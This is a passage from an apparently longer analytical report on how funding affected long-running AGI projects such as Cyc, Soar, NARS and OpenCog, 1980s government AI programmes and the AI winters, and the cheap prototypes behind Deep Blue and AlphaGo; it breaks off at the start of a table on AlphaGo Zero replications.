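Some AGI projects have worked on one design for decades with budgets that a large AI company would now spend in days. None of the four covered here, Cyc, Soar, NARS and OpenCog, has produced AGI. Cyc, which began in 1984, tried to give a computer common sense by writing that knowledge down. For almost 40 years it kept the same leader, the same basic idea and enough money to employ dozens of staff, which makes it the clearest test of steady funding for one design. Soar and NARS were academic projects, and OpenCog passed through several organisations and a complete rewrite.

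### The two programs that led to Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, had first tried to build programs that made discoveries by themselves. The first was AM, or Automated Mathematician (1976). It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One heuristic was that if a concept had very few examples, a slightly looser version might be more interesting. AM scored every possible task and always worked on the highest-scoring one. It reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), although Lenat had to recognise and name them.

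AM then stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat worked out that each good discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. The program would therefore make roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics, and it couldn't invent new ones.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could invent new heuristics. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller*, a war game set in space. Most players entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. It won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had checked the program's work every morning and deleted its bad ideas, and he gave it 40% of the credit for the first win. But EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas, because it needed heuristics to invent heuristics, and those ran out too.

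Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck like this because they know so much about the world and can draw analogies from it. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a doctor who compares an infection to an enemy army and so thinks of containing it. A program with knowledge of both medicine and war could turn a rule about infiltrating an enemy into a suggestion for a new medical rule. It would also learn faster as its knowledge grew, because it could store each new fact as a variation on an old one.

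### The plan: write down common sense until the program can read

Lenat thought a program would need common sense before it could acquire so much knowledge by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Here "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which group is meant.

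Lenat's solution was to have people enter the first million or so facts and rules by hand, in a logical language that the program could reason with. These would be things that encyclopaedias leave out, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments.

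Cyc's first plan was to encode 400 encyclopaedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. Most articles were one paragraph long, and one person could encode a paragraph in about a day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take about 150 researcher-years, or under eight years for a team of twenty. In 1986 Lenat gave a much higher estimate of at least 1,000 researcher-years and 250,000 rules, and probably twice that.

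### What Cyc cost and who paid

For its first ten years, Cyc got its money from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American technology companies had set up because they feared Japanese competition. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), MCC only asked the project's managers to report once or twice a year. The project became an independent company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. It won its first large government contract in 1996, and after that about half of its revenue came from US government agencies and half from companies. In 2005 it had no debt and 54 employees, who owned all its stock.

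Published figures for Cyc's cost differ. Copeland, in *CYC*, gives an initial budget of $50 million. According to Cycorp's website, $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade, but another figure for the total cost up to 2002 is only $60 million, of which $25 million came from the military. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had taken "a person-century of effort". If it had cost $100 million by then, each person-year would have cost $1 million, so the website's figure is probably too high, unless Lenat left out many of the staff.

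*Cyc*, Liu's essay based on archival research, estimates that the whole project took $200 million and 2,000 researcher-years over 40 years and produced 30 million rules. That is an average of $5 million a year, or $100,000 per researcher-year. Under its reported compute contract, Anthropic would spend $200 million in about five days.

### The dates that passed

Lenat made many public forecasts, and most of them came with a date or a number.

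| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team switched to knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out |
| 1991 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc would learn more easily by reading | About 1 million by 1995 |
| 1995 | Good prospects for learning and understanding language within ten years | In 2005 Lenat still hoped that Cyc would eventually read unaided |
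| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 30 million by 2022 |
| 2001 | By 2011, Cyc would know everything that humanity knows | It didn't |

The estimated number of facts Cyc would need rose from about a million in the 1980s to 10 million in 1991 and 100 million in 2001, which Lenat then thought was about as many as a typical person knows. Cyc passed the first two estimates without starting to learn by itself.

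In 2015 Lenat said that Cyc was 95% of the way to being able to take over its own education. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance. But in 2023, the year Lenat died, staff were still checking every new rule by hand.

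Cyc was meant to start teaching itself, which should have made each new assertion much cheaper to add. The cost per assertion fell from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, which is a useful saving but a small one for a system that was supposed to teach itself. The fall may instead reflect a change in the material. After 2015 much of it came from commercial customers, and a company's written rules are easier to encode than facts that nobody has ever put into words. Lenat's team once estimated that one common-sense rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. At that rate, 30 million of them would have taken 20,000 researcher-years, ten times the actual effort, so most of Cyc's assertions must have been much simpler.

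### Did Cyc have too little money?

There is some evidence that it did. In 2005 Lenat said that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go, and the rest paid for work that customers wanted. If that was true of every year after 1994, only a little over 1,000 of the 2,000 researcher-years went towards the original goal. A richer project could have skipped the customer work. It could also have finished sooner by hiring more people, because two hundred people would have needed ten years for work that took Cyc about forty.

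On the other hand, Cyc eventually received roughly the amount of work Lenat had asked for. The 1986 estimate was 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years, and even the half of Cyc's work that went towards the goal falls within that range. Cyc also ended up with about 120 times as many assertions as the minimum number of rules in the estimate. The project more or less completed the planned work without getting the expected result, whereas in most projects that miss their dates, the work turns out to be bigger than planned.

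More money would have bought more assertions. Going from 30 million to 100 million would cost about $49 million at the later price per assertion and $350 million at the earlier one. That is 10 to 70 years of Cycorp's average budget, but a large technology company could pay it out of one year's research spending. It is unclear whether Cyc would then start to learn, since it hadn't at 1 million or 10 million assertions.

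### Was the design wrong?

The worst problem was turning English into Cyc's logical language. Translating the other way was fairly easy, and Cyc could do it by about 2000. In 2006 Cycorp's staff tested a system that searched the web for new facts and checked them against what Cyc already knew. About half of the sentences it produced were correct. That is too few for a program that learns by reading, because its later conclusions will depend on those facts.

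Reasoning was also slow. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that a logical language that can express anything people say in English is too rich for a program to reason with quickly, so most designers settle for a simpler one. Cyc kept the rich language and added more than 1,000 specialised reasoning programs, each of which was fast at one kind of problem. The most general one was so slow that Cyc worked faster without it, and Cycorp turned it off in 2010. Relying on specialised programs was good engineering, but people often had to write new code for a new kind of problem.

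Copeland examined how Cyc dealt with substances, causes, the effects of change and contradictory beliefs, and found its solutions disappointing.

The best evidence against Cyc's design came later, from language models. Lenat argued in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "they" refers to in the sentence about the police. Language models now routinely get such sentences right, and they learned to do so from text, without anybody first entering a million facts. Lenat could not have built one in 1984, when no budget could have bought the necessary computers. But he based his whole plan on the mistaken claim that a computer needs hand-written common sense before it can read.

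### Would tests or outside researchers have helped?

Cycorp tested Cyc internally, but outsiders had no published results. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* describes the company's system for setting Cyc challenges and making sure that new entries did not spoil old ones. Davis (2016) complains in *Evaluating CYC* that the number of published examples of Cyc's reasoning is "astonishingly small" and that anyone who asks what interesting things people have done with Cyc will hardly get an answer.

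Cyc was hard to test fairly because it had no particular task, such as translation, whose output anybody could check. Nearly everything in it was presumably true, since people had written it, so the important thing to measure was how much was missing, and nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with. Davis proposed an outside evaluation by four or five experts working several months each, with about as many consultants and some help from Cycorp. That might have taken a few researcher-years, compared with the roughly 2,000 that went into Cyc. The evaluation wouldn't have made Cyc more capable, but if somebody had done it in 1995, the project's funders could have compared how well Cyc could read with the project's forecasts and decided whether to carry on, change the design or stop.

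The same secrecy cut Cyc off from other researchers. Davis found that those who needed a store of everyday knowledge would use Wikipedia or almost anything else before Cyc.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp and suggests that one reason was that the system was closed. Cycorp did release free versions, including OpenCyc, which contained a small part of Cyc's knowledge, mostly about which things belong to which categories. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

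Cyc's isolation probably hurt it more by limiting what it took from other research than by limiting what it shared. Lenat dismissed neural networks and statistical learning for decades as attempts to get a "free lunch", so Cyc gained little from the methods that improved fastest. It had to do nearly everything itself, which is when a small budget hurts most.

These causes are hard to separate because they made each other worse. Selling Cyc to customers kept the project going but also gave Cycorp a reason to keep the system secret. Secrecy prevented outside tests, so a wrong design could survive longer. The design looks like the most important of the four causes, since it is the only one that would have stopped Cyc however much money it had.

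### What its defenders say

Lenat's forecasts were confident, but in 1995 he also wrote that the project had begun "knowing we had little chance of success", because there seemed to be no alternative. If Cyc is judged as a long shot, $200 million over 40 years was a small price for a thorough test of an important idea.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, calls Cyc "neither a success nor a failure". He points out that few AI companies last close to 40 years. Customers kept paying, and even Davis takes this as a sign that they were reasonably satisfied. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. Lenat said that about 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there before the project started. If so, the general knowledge was useful, though the number comes from Cyc's maker. A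 company can also survive by selling good database software without bringing AGI any closer.

Lenat and Marcus also argue that language models need something like Cyc, because the models produce plausible answers, while Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. Their examples of failure date from 2023, when ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. Models have become far better at reasoning since then, and they now write mathematical proofs that a separate program checks line by line. This supports part of the argument, since a strict logical checker makes a language model more trustworthy. But the checker contains only the rules of logic and some mathematics, and it doesn't need 30 million facts about everyday life.

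### Soar

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Soar treats every task as a series of choices between possible next steps, and uses if-then rules to choose. When the rules don't settle a choice, Soar treats that as a new problem, solves it, and saves the solution as a new rule that will settle the same choice next time.

Soar's design follows human psychology. Newell wanted one theory to explain how people remember, decide and learn, and Soar's basic decision cycle corresponds to about a twentieth of a second of human thought. Soar doesn't copy the brain's anatomy, so it counts as not modelled on the brain.

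University research groups have done most of the work on Soar, and the US military has provided much of the money. In its best-known demonstration, in 1997, a version called TacAir-Soar flew simulated American aircraft in a large military exercise. It flew more than 700 missions in two days, using over 5,000 hand-written rules. Later versions learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in English.

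In the 2020s Laird's group began to use language models as a source of knowledge for Soar, which checks whether their suggestions make sense for the task. This spillover from other organisations' work is very useful to a small group. For the price of a few queries, it can now get much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff spent decades writing down. Soar is still a working research tool, and people still have to adapt it to each new use.

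### NARS

Pei Wang began developing NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, in the 1980s and has continued the work at Temple University in Philadelphia. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. NARS is designed to run without all the facts or enough time, so every belief in the system is open to revision.

The method is simple enough to show in a few lines. Suppose that NARS has *w* pieces of evidence about a statement, and *w⁺* of them support it. It stores two numbers:

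frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

If NARS has input about four ravens, all of them black, it gives "ravens are black" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. After 99 black ravens, the frequency is still 1, but the confidence is 0.99. One white raven would then lower the frequency only to 0.99, whereas after four black ravens it would have lowered it to 0.8. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

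NARS is much smaller than Cyc. For most of its history it has consisted of one professor with a few students and volunteers, and no budget for large experiments. Programmers have used its open-source versions to control simple robots and play simple video games. Researchers working with Cisco also tried one on street cameras, where it reasoned about events such as people stepping into traffic. These results are respectable for such a small group, but they are far from AGI.

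NARS's slow progress is hard to interpret because its theory might be wrong, or it might be right and need a hundred times as much work. After about 40 years, a team of five has put in 200 researcher-years, a tenth of what Cyc used. We can learn a good deal about Cyc's design from its failure because the project carried out most of its plan. NARS has had too little work for us to learn as much from its results.

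### OpenCog and Goertzel's forecasts

Ben Goertzel has pursued AGI through a series of organisations. Webmind, a company founded in the late 1990s, employed more than a hundred people at its peak and ran out of money in 2001. Its successor, Novamente, was much smaller. In 2008 Goertzel and colleagues released part of Novamente's software as OpenCog, which anybody could use and change.

OpenCog stores all its knowledge in one large network and applies several methods to it, including logical reasoning with probabilities and a process that evolves small programs. Goertzel's idea is that when one method gets stuck, another can help. Early demonstrations included virtual dogs that learned tricks from a human teacher. Goertzel and colleagues later decided that the software was too slow and awkward to expand, and began to rebuild it as OpenCog Hyperon. They released an early version in 2024, after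 about 16 years of work on OpenCog.

Goertzel's forecasts usually depend on funding. In the title of a 2006 talk, Goertzel predicted a "positive singularity" (a good outcome from machines cleverer than people) in ten years "if we really, really try". In 2020 Goertzel thought human-level AGI was five to seven years away (2025 to 2027), given reasonable funding. In 2024 Goertzel said it could plausibly arrive in three to eight years.

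SingularityNET, an organisation that Goertzel leads, raised about $36 million from a sale of digital tokens in 2017, and in 2024 it announced that it would spend $53 million on computers for AGI. These sums are larger than most small projects ever receive, though SingularityNET also had to use its money to build an online market for AI services. OpenCog Hyperon has not shown anything close to human-level intelligence.

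Nobody can say whether the forecast of 2020 failed, because Goertzel didn't say how much funding would be reasonable. If he meant ten times what the project got, the project had a tenth of the full budget. With a duplication exponent between 0.4 and 1, a search that takes five to seven years on the full budget would then take between 13 and 70 years, which would move the forecast date for AGI to between 2033 and 2090. A forecast of this kind is only useful to a funder if it specifies a sum and something the project will be able to do after a year or two of receiving it.

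### How many small projects there are

These four projects are well known partly because they lasted. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has tried to count all AGI projects. Its first survey, by Seth Baum in 2017, found 45. The second, by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum in 2020, found 72 in 37 countries, though part of the increase came from projects the first survey had missed. Most were small or medium-sized. In 2017 the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a brain.

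The surveys count projects that were active at the time, so they provide little information about the ones that closed early. Anyone who looks only at Cyc and Soar will overestimate how long a small project is likely to last. Webmind had far more staff than NARS but lasted about four years.

These cases also cannot show how much difference a budget makes, because nobody ran any of the projects twice with different amounts of money. Cyc had more money than NARS, but it also had a different design, leader and customers. Goertzel's organisations come closest to a comparison, since the same person led them on very different budgets. But the software changed between them and computers became hundreds of times cheaper, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the money.

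Their failure to reach AGI is also weaker evidence than it seems. Together the four projects have run for about 150 years. If every project had the same chance of success in every year, 150 years without success would rule out a yearly chance much above 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But a 2% yearly chance gives a 45% chance of success over 30 years, which most funders would welcome. The true chance is surely far lower for a project like Cyc, but the evidence for that comes mainly from its attempts at reading rather than from how long it ran.

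## Large government programmes and funding cuts

In the 1980s Japan and the United States each ran a crash programme to make computers that could reason, spending a large budget on that goal within about ten years. Both fell well short of expectations. Governments also cut AI funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, yet AI research seems to have kept growing. The increases and the cuts were both smaller than they look, so these cases are weak evidence that money hardly matters.

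### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its research institute, ICOT, borrowed engineers from Japanese computer makers for ten years, then spent another year finishing and evaluating the work. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. That comes to about 1,000 researcher-years, half of what Cyc used in 40 years. Each researcher-year cost roughly four times as much as Cyc's, presumably in large part because the project also paid for experimental computers.

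The new computers were supposed to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*. ICOT based the project on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. For example, given a list of everyone's parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the program can list all the grandparents without being told how to search. Since the rules don't have to run in a fixed order, ICOT hoped many processors could work on one program at the same time. It designed its own programming language and computers to make this possible.

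ICOT built parallel computers that ran logic programs, and software for them. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project "an outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for both machines and software, and that parallel processing made them much faster. But Bibel had shared the project's vision since 1979 and had lectured at its first conference, so he was partly judging his own ideas. He also wrote that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure" so far. He expected its economic impact to become enormous later, but more than 30 years on, logic programming is still a specialist tool.

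Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research meant to benefit the international community and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is a fair answer to complaints about sales, but basic research succeeds when other researchers build on it, and most AI researchers went on to use statistics and neural networks instead.

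### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Japanese plan alarmed the US Congress as well as the American companies whose consortium first paid for Cyc. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. It wanted machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that the initiative had cost just over $1 billion by 1993.

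DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative planned to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time, then combine them in three military products: a driverless vehicle for the army, a computer co-pilot for the air force and battle-planning software for the navy. Much of the AI work depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

| Part of the programme | Result |
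|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle | Avoided obstacles in tests in 1987; DARPA cancelled it soon afterwards |
| Computer co-pilot | Some useful components, but no finished co-pilot |
| Naval planning software | Did in 90 minutes work that took staff 15 hours |
| Speech recognition | By 1989, recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as people talk |
| Parallel computers | Set speed records, but were very hard to program |
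| General-purpose expert system | Never combined the planned abilities in one program |
| Computer vision | No reliable general method |

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved machine intelligence because it never combined its parts into one system. They still think DARPA spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes do. By the early 1990s the agency had quietly replaced the original goal with faster computing. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress didn't ask DARPA to account for it.

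### How a large budget can commit a project to the wrong design

To get hundreds of millions of dollars, a programme's leaders usually have to promise a particular result and a way of reaching it. They then sign contracts, hire staff and build machines to suit that plan. If a better method appears five years later, switching means throwing much of this away and admitting to the funders that the plan was wrong.

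ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project, committed to logic programming in 1982 and built special computers for it. Meanwhile, ordinary computers improved every year because a whole industry was paying for their development. According to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, the project's yearly spending was less than 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development. By the time the project ended, ordinary workstations were overtaking its machines and cost much less.

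Suppose a special machine is designed to be ten times as fast as the ordinary computers available when work on it starts. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they catch up 6.6 years after that start, and building the machine takes up part of that time. The designers can keep their lead only by bringing out faster versions as often as ordinary computers improve. Makers of AI chips can afford to do that today because they have so many customers, but ICOT had hardly any.

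DARPA made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. It bought researchers special computers for LISP, then the main programming language of AI, just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations, but it soon corrected this. Carnegie Mellon University later put one of its driverless vehicles on the road using an ordinary laptop unrelated to the programme.

Strategic Computing's dependence on components that nobody had invented was a larger problem than any inflexibility in its plan. Nobody knew how to write a program that could reliably turn the millions of data points from a camera into a description of a road. The Apollo spacecraft had over seven million parts, but its engineers either had them or knew roughly how to make them. An inflexible plan can't explain most of Strategic Computing's failures because its managers kept changing the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts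 to impose a management scheme in ten years.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who ran DARPA's main computing office from 1987 to 1989, said that if the idea is missing, "you can't create it by a crash program". He compared the pursuit of AI to rowing to the moon, which is impossible however many rowers you add. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same difference between grind and insight. This distinction fits vision and expert systems well, but it fits speech recognition less well, because speech recognition improved year after year with steady funding. From the late 1980s DARPA gave every speech team the same recordings and compared their accuracy at annual meetings, so the teams could see which methods worked, while there was no such test for an expert system that was supposed to do everything.

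### What the programmes left behind

Defenders of both programmes point to the people the programmes trained and the tools they paid for. By autumn 1988 Strategic Computing had helped fund about 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates. It also supported a service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers, who could otherwise rarely have tested their designs. Roland and Shiman think the Fifth Generation project also strengthened computing in Japan considerably.

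DART, a planning tool added late to Strategic Computing, helped the US Army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people say its contribution to the Gulf War alone justified everything the programme spent on AI. This is hard to check, since the army would have moved the corps without DART, but planning would have taken longer.

Most of these benefits help whoever builds AGI later, so they affect the date when somebody succeeds more than the programme's own chances. DARPA could have paid for the degrees and the chip service without promising thinking machines, although Congress might not have given it a billion dollars for those alone.

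In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen complains that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money. Bowen wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking research instead. But the web ran on the internet, which grew out of networks that DARPA had been funding since the 1960s. Berners-Lee needed little money partly because others had already spent heavily on this infrastructure.

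### The Lighthill report in Britain

The best-known cut began with a report by James Lighthill, a mathematician who specialised in fluid flow. Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess AI because it was receiving more and more grant applications in the field. He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it the following year in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973). Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He was dismissive of the work between them, which aimed at general intelligence and often involved building robots.

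One of his arguments was that when a program looks for a proof, the number of possible combinations of steps grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there are ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further. A bigger hardware budget would therefore be nearly useless until somebody found a better way to choose the steps. He was right about that kind of search, and programs have since got around the problem largely by learning which steps to try first.

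The report reflected more than scientific judgement. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council had steered Lighthill towards a conclusion beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He spent 39 working days on the work and charged £491.40. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that Lighthill claimed no earlier acquaintance with the field.

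Many people hold Lighthill's 1973 report largely responsible for the sharp slowdown in British AI research that followed. Lighthill denied that it had done so much harm, and wrote in 1982 that the reorganisation after it had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, the main British centre. That same year Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In 1983, after about ten lean years, Britain began a large computing programme called Alvey, partly in response to Japan's.

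### Two rounds of cuts in the United States

In 1970, with the Vietnam War making the military unpopular, Congress told the Defense Department to stop doing basic research. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept many of the changes it had made. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's total budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979.

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, kept its computing office's budget flat and demanded practical results. Basic research fell from about 60% of that budget to about 40%. He also cut speech research drastically after it missed its targets.

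Schwartz cut his office's budget for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He visited research groups, asked what new ideas they had, and decided that many had none. His successor restored the AI funding soon afterwards.

In both of these lean periods, known as "AI winters", DARPA kept much of the money in computing. Heilmeier moved it to applied work, and Schwartz moved it to parallel computers. Companies were also doing more research of their own. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s and 15% by 1979, largely because the computer industry had grown so much.

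### Do the winters show up in the record?

If AI progress depended strongly on government funding, output should have dipped during the AI winters. Douglas and Verstyuk remark in a footnote that the winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not look like outliers in their model of AI output, though this is weaker evidence against a strong dependence than it seems.

The data before 2000 have only one point per decade. There are 26 observations for AI papers, and if the yearly ones run from 2000 to 2022, only three cover the earlier decades. For patents, only two do. The measures of performance on AI tests, apart from chess, start after both AI winters had ended. If the number of papers normally doubled every ten years but stopped growing from 1974 to 1980, the 1980 figure would be about a third below the trend, on a chart where output rises about thirtyfold in 50 years. Nobody could tell a single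 low point of that size from ordinary noise.

The model also contains no figures for AI funding. It uses US businesses' total computer purchases and the total number of people working as computer scientists or systems analysts. The model holds AI's share of this computing constant, but a funding cut would change that share.

Better hardware could also hide the effect of a funding cut. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, an eightfold increase in computing power over a six-year winter raises output by about 52% on its own. If two-fifths of the researchers left during those six years, output would stop growing but would not fall.

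Counts of papers and patents are also a poor measure of the research lost in an AI winter. When Heilmeier moved DARPA towards applied work, researchers may have published as many papers as before while some lines of basic research stopped. If a cut delayed an important method by ten years, the number of papers would not measure the delay. The counts can also overstate the loss, because researchers who stop calling their work "AI" to please funders drop out of the statistics while doing the same work. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of AI who spoke on a panel organised by Archives of IT, thinks we should stop telling the history of AI as a series of summers and winters.

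The finding makes it less likely that the AI winters stopped research for decades, but it is compatible with a pause of several years.

### How strongly does progress depend on funding?

The effect of money is hard to separate from the effect of results, because disappointing results also cause cuts. Heilmeier cut speech research because it had missed its targets, and Schwartz cut expert systems because he thought they had reached a dead end. Progress in these areas might have been slow even on full budgets. Simple comparisons of years of high and low funding therefore tend to overestimate what the money achieved. Funding increases cause the same problem when funders choose a field because it is already doing well, as DARPA did when it saw how fast chips were improving.

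Cuts unrelated to results are better evidence. In December 1985 a new law required automatic spending cuts to balance the US federal budget, and Strategic Computing's funding was cut along with that of much of the government. The table compares the programme's originally planned funding with what it received, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
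| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The programme got about three-quarters of the planned money over these four years. The 1985 shortfall predated the law and arose mainly because DARPA had handed some chip research to the missile defence programme. Some insiders blame the cuts for the original programme's failure to achieve more.

The budget for parallel computers fell most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986. Its manager protected the prototype machines, which lost less than 4% of their funding, and cut the rest by 86%, including software and programming tools. The machines arrived and were fast, but programmers found them very hard to use. The missing software probably contributed to that, even though the missile defence programme later put $209 million into this work.

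The AI budget fell only slightly, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, and rose to $22.9 million the next year. Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the failures in vision and general-purpose expert systems, although some AI teams were waiting for parallel computers that never came.

The surges and cuts were also too small to test the effect of money properly. Strategic Computing made up about half the budget of DARPA's main computing office, so it roughly doubled what the office could spend. If the duplication exponent λ is between 0.4 and 1, doubling a budget lets researchers achieve in ten years what would otherwise take 13 to 20. Schwartz's cut of about a third would have slowed the groups it affected by 15% to 34%, which over three years is a delay of six months to a year.

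If machine intelligence was still several decades away in 1983, bringing it forward by three to ten years would not have produced it by 1993, and a one-year delay would have made little difference. The history of these programmes therefore fits a λ of 0.4 about as well as a λ of 1. But it is evidence against the beliefs that a government can get machine intelligence by a fixed date if it spends enough, and that a few years of reduced funding will stop the field.

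## From cheap prototypes to expensive systems: chess, Go and language models

Strategic Computing and Japan's Fifth Generation project committed large budgets before anyone had a working example of what they were meant to build. In AI's best-known successes, a few people usually got a cheap version working before the big money came. The history mostly supports the idea that a small budget is enough to find an idea and a large one is needed to show how much it is worth. But the cheap versions relied on expensive resources that other people had paid for, and some important improvements came only from large experiments.

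### Chess: from a $5,000 machine to Deep Blue

In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu was a graduate student in chip design at Carnegie Mellon University. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built Belle, a leading chess machine of the time, at Bell Labs in six months. It examined 160,000 positions a second and played like a national master. Experiments with Belle had shown that looking one half-move (a move by one player) further ahead added about 200 points to its rating. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls that he and his fellow students worked out from this that Belle, which was about 800 points below the world champion, would have to look four half-moves further ahead to match the champion. Each extra half-move took about six times as much calculation, so four would take about 1,300 times as much (6^4).

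Hsu therefore had a rough compute threshold before he built anything, though the students doubted that speed alone would be enough. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle.

Hsu redesigned Belle's move generator to fit on one chip, while a rival team at the same university used 64. He and his colleagues built a machine called ChipTest around his chip. After seven weeks of preparation, they entered it in a computer tournament in 1986 and won half their games. They won the event the next year. Hsu's supervisor then gave them about $5,000 to build Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

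The $5,000 did not include the students' pay, the university's computers or years of public spending on MOSIS. Hsu had his chip made through this manufacturing service for university researchers, which Strategic Computing helped to fund.

IBM hired Hsu and two of his colleagues in 1989, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. About half a dozen people worked on the machine for the next eight years, which comes to roughly 50 researcher-years, or $10 million at $200,000 each. IBM also paid for a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, and Hsu gives no figure for the total.

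Faster hardware was not enough. According to Tom's Hardware, a 1995 prototype that examined 3 to 5 million positions a second lost to a program running on an ordinary personal computer. The 1996 version examined 100 million and still lost its match against Kasparov. IBM then brought in a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, who played the machine every day and looked for positions it misjudged. Hsu thinks the 1996 version would have lost the last game of the 1997 match, which the improved version won because it valued attacks on the king more highly. By 2005, he said, a single chip could do all of Deep Blue's core calculations.

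### Go: a cheap idea, an expensive proof and a cheap copy

Go programs were weak until 2006, when Rémi Coulom, a French researcher working alone, wrote Crazy Stone. It evaluated a position by playing out many partly random games from it, and spent more time on the moves that did well. In 2014 two small groups, one of them two people in Edinburgh, trained neural networks to predict the moves of strong players.

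DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, combined these methods in AlphaGo. The 2016 paper describing it had 20 authors. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

Training the networks for the 2015 version took about four weeks on 50 graphics chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100,000, so the final training run can't have been the main expense. DeepMind probably spent far more on salaries and on the experiments that led to the final design. For the match, DeepMind ran the program on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, but a version on a single computer had already won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

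The next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned without any human games and needed much more compute. Dan Huang, a software engineer, estimated that renting the hardware would have cost $35 million. Others then made the method cheaper.

| Program | Who | Hardware | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
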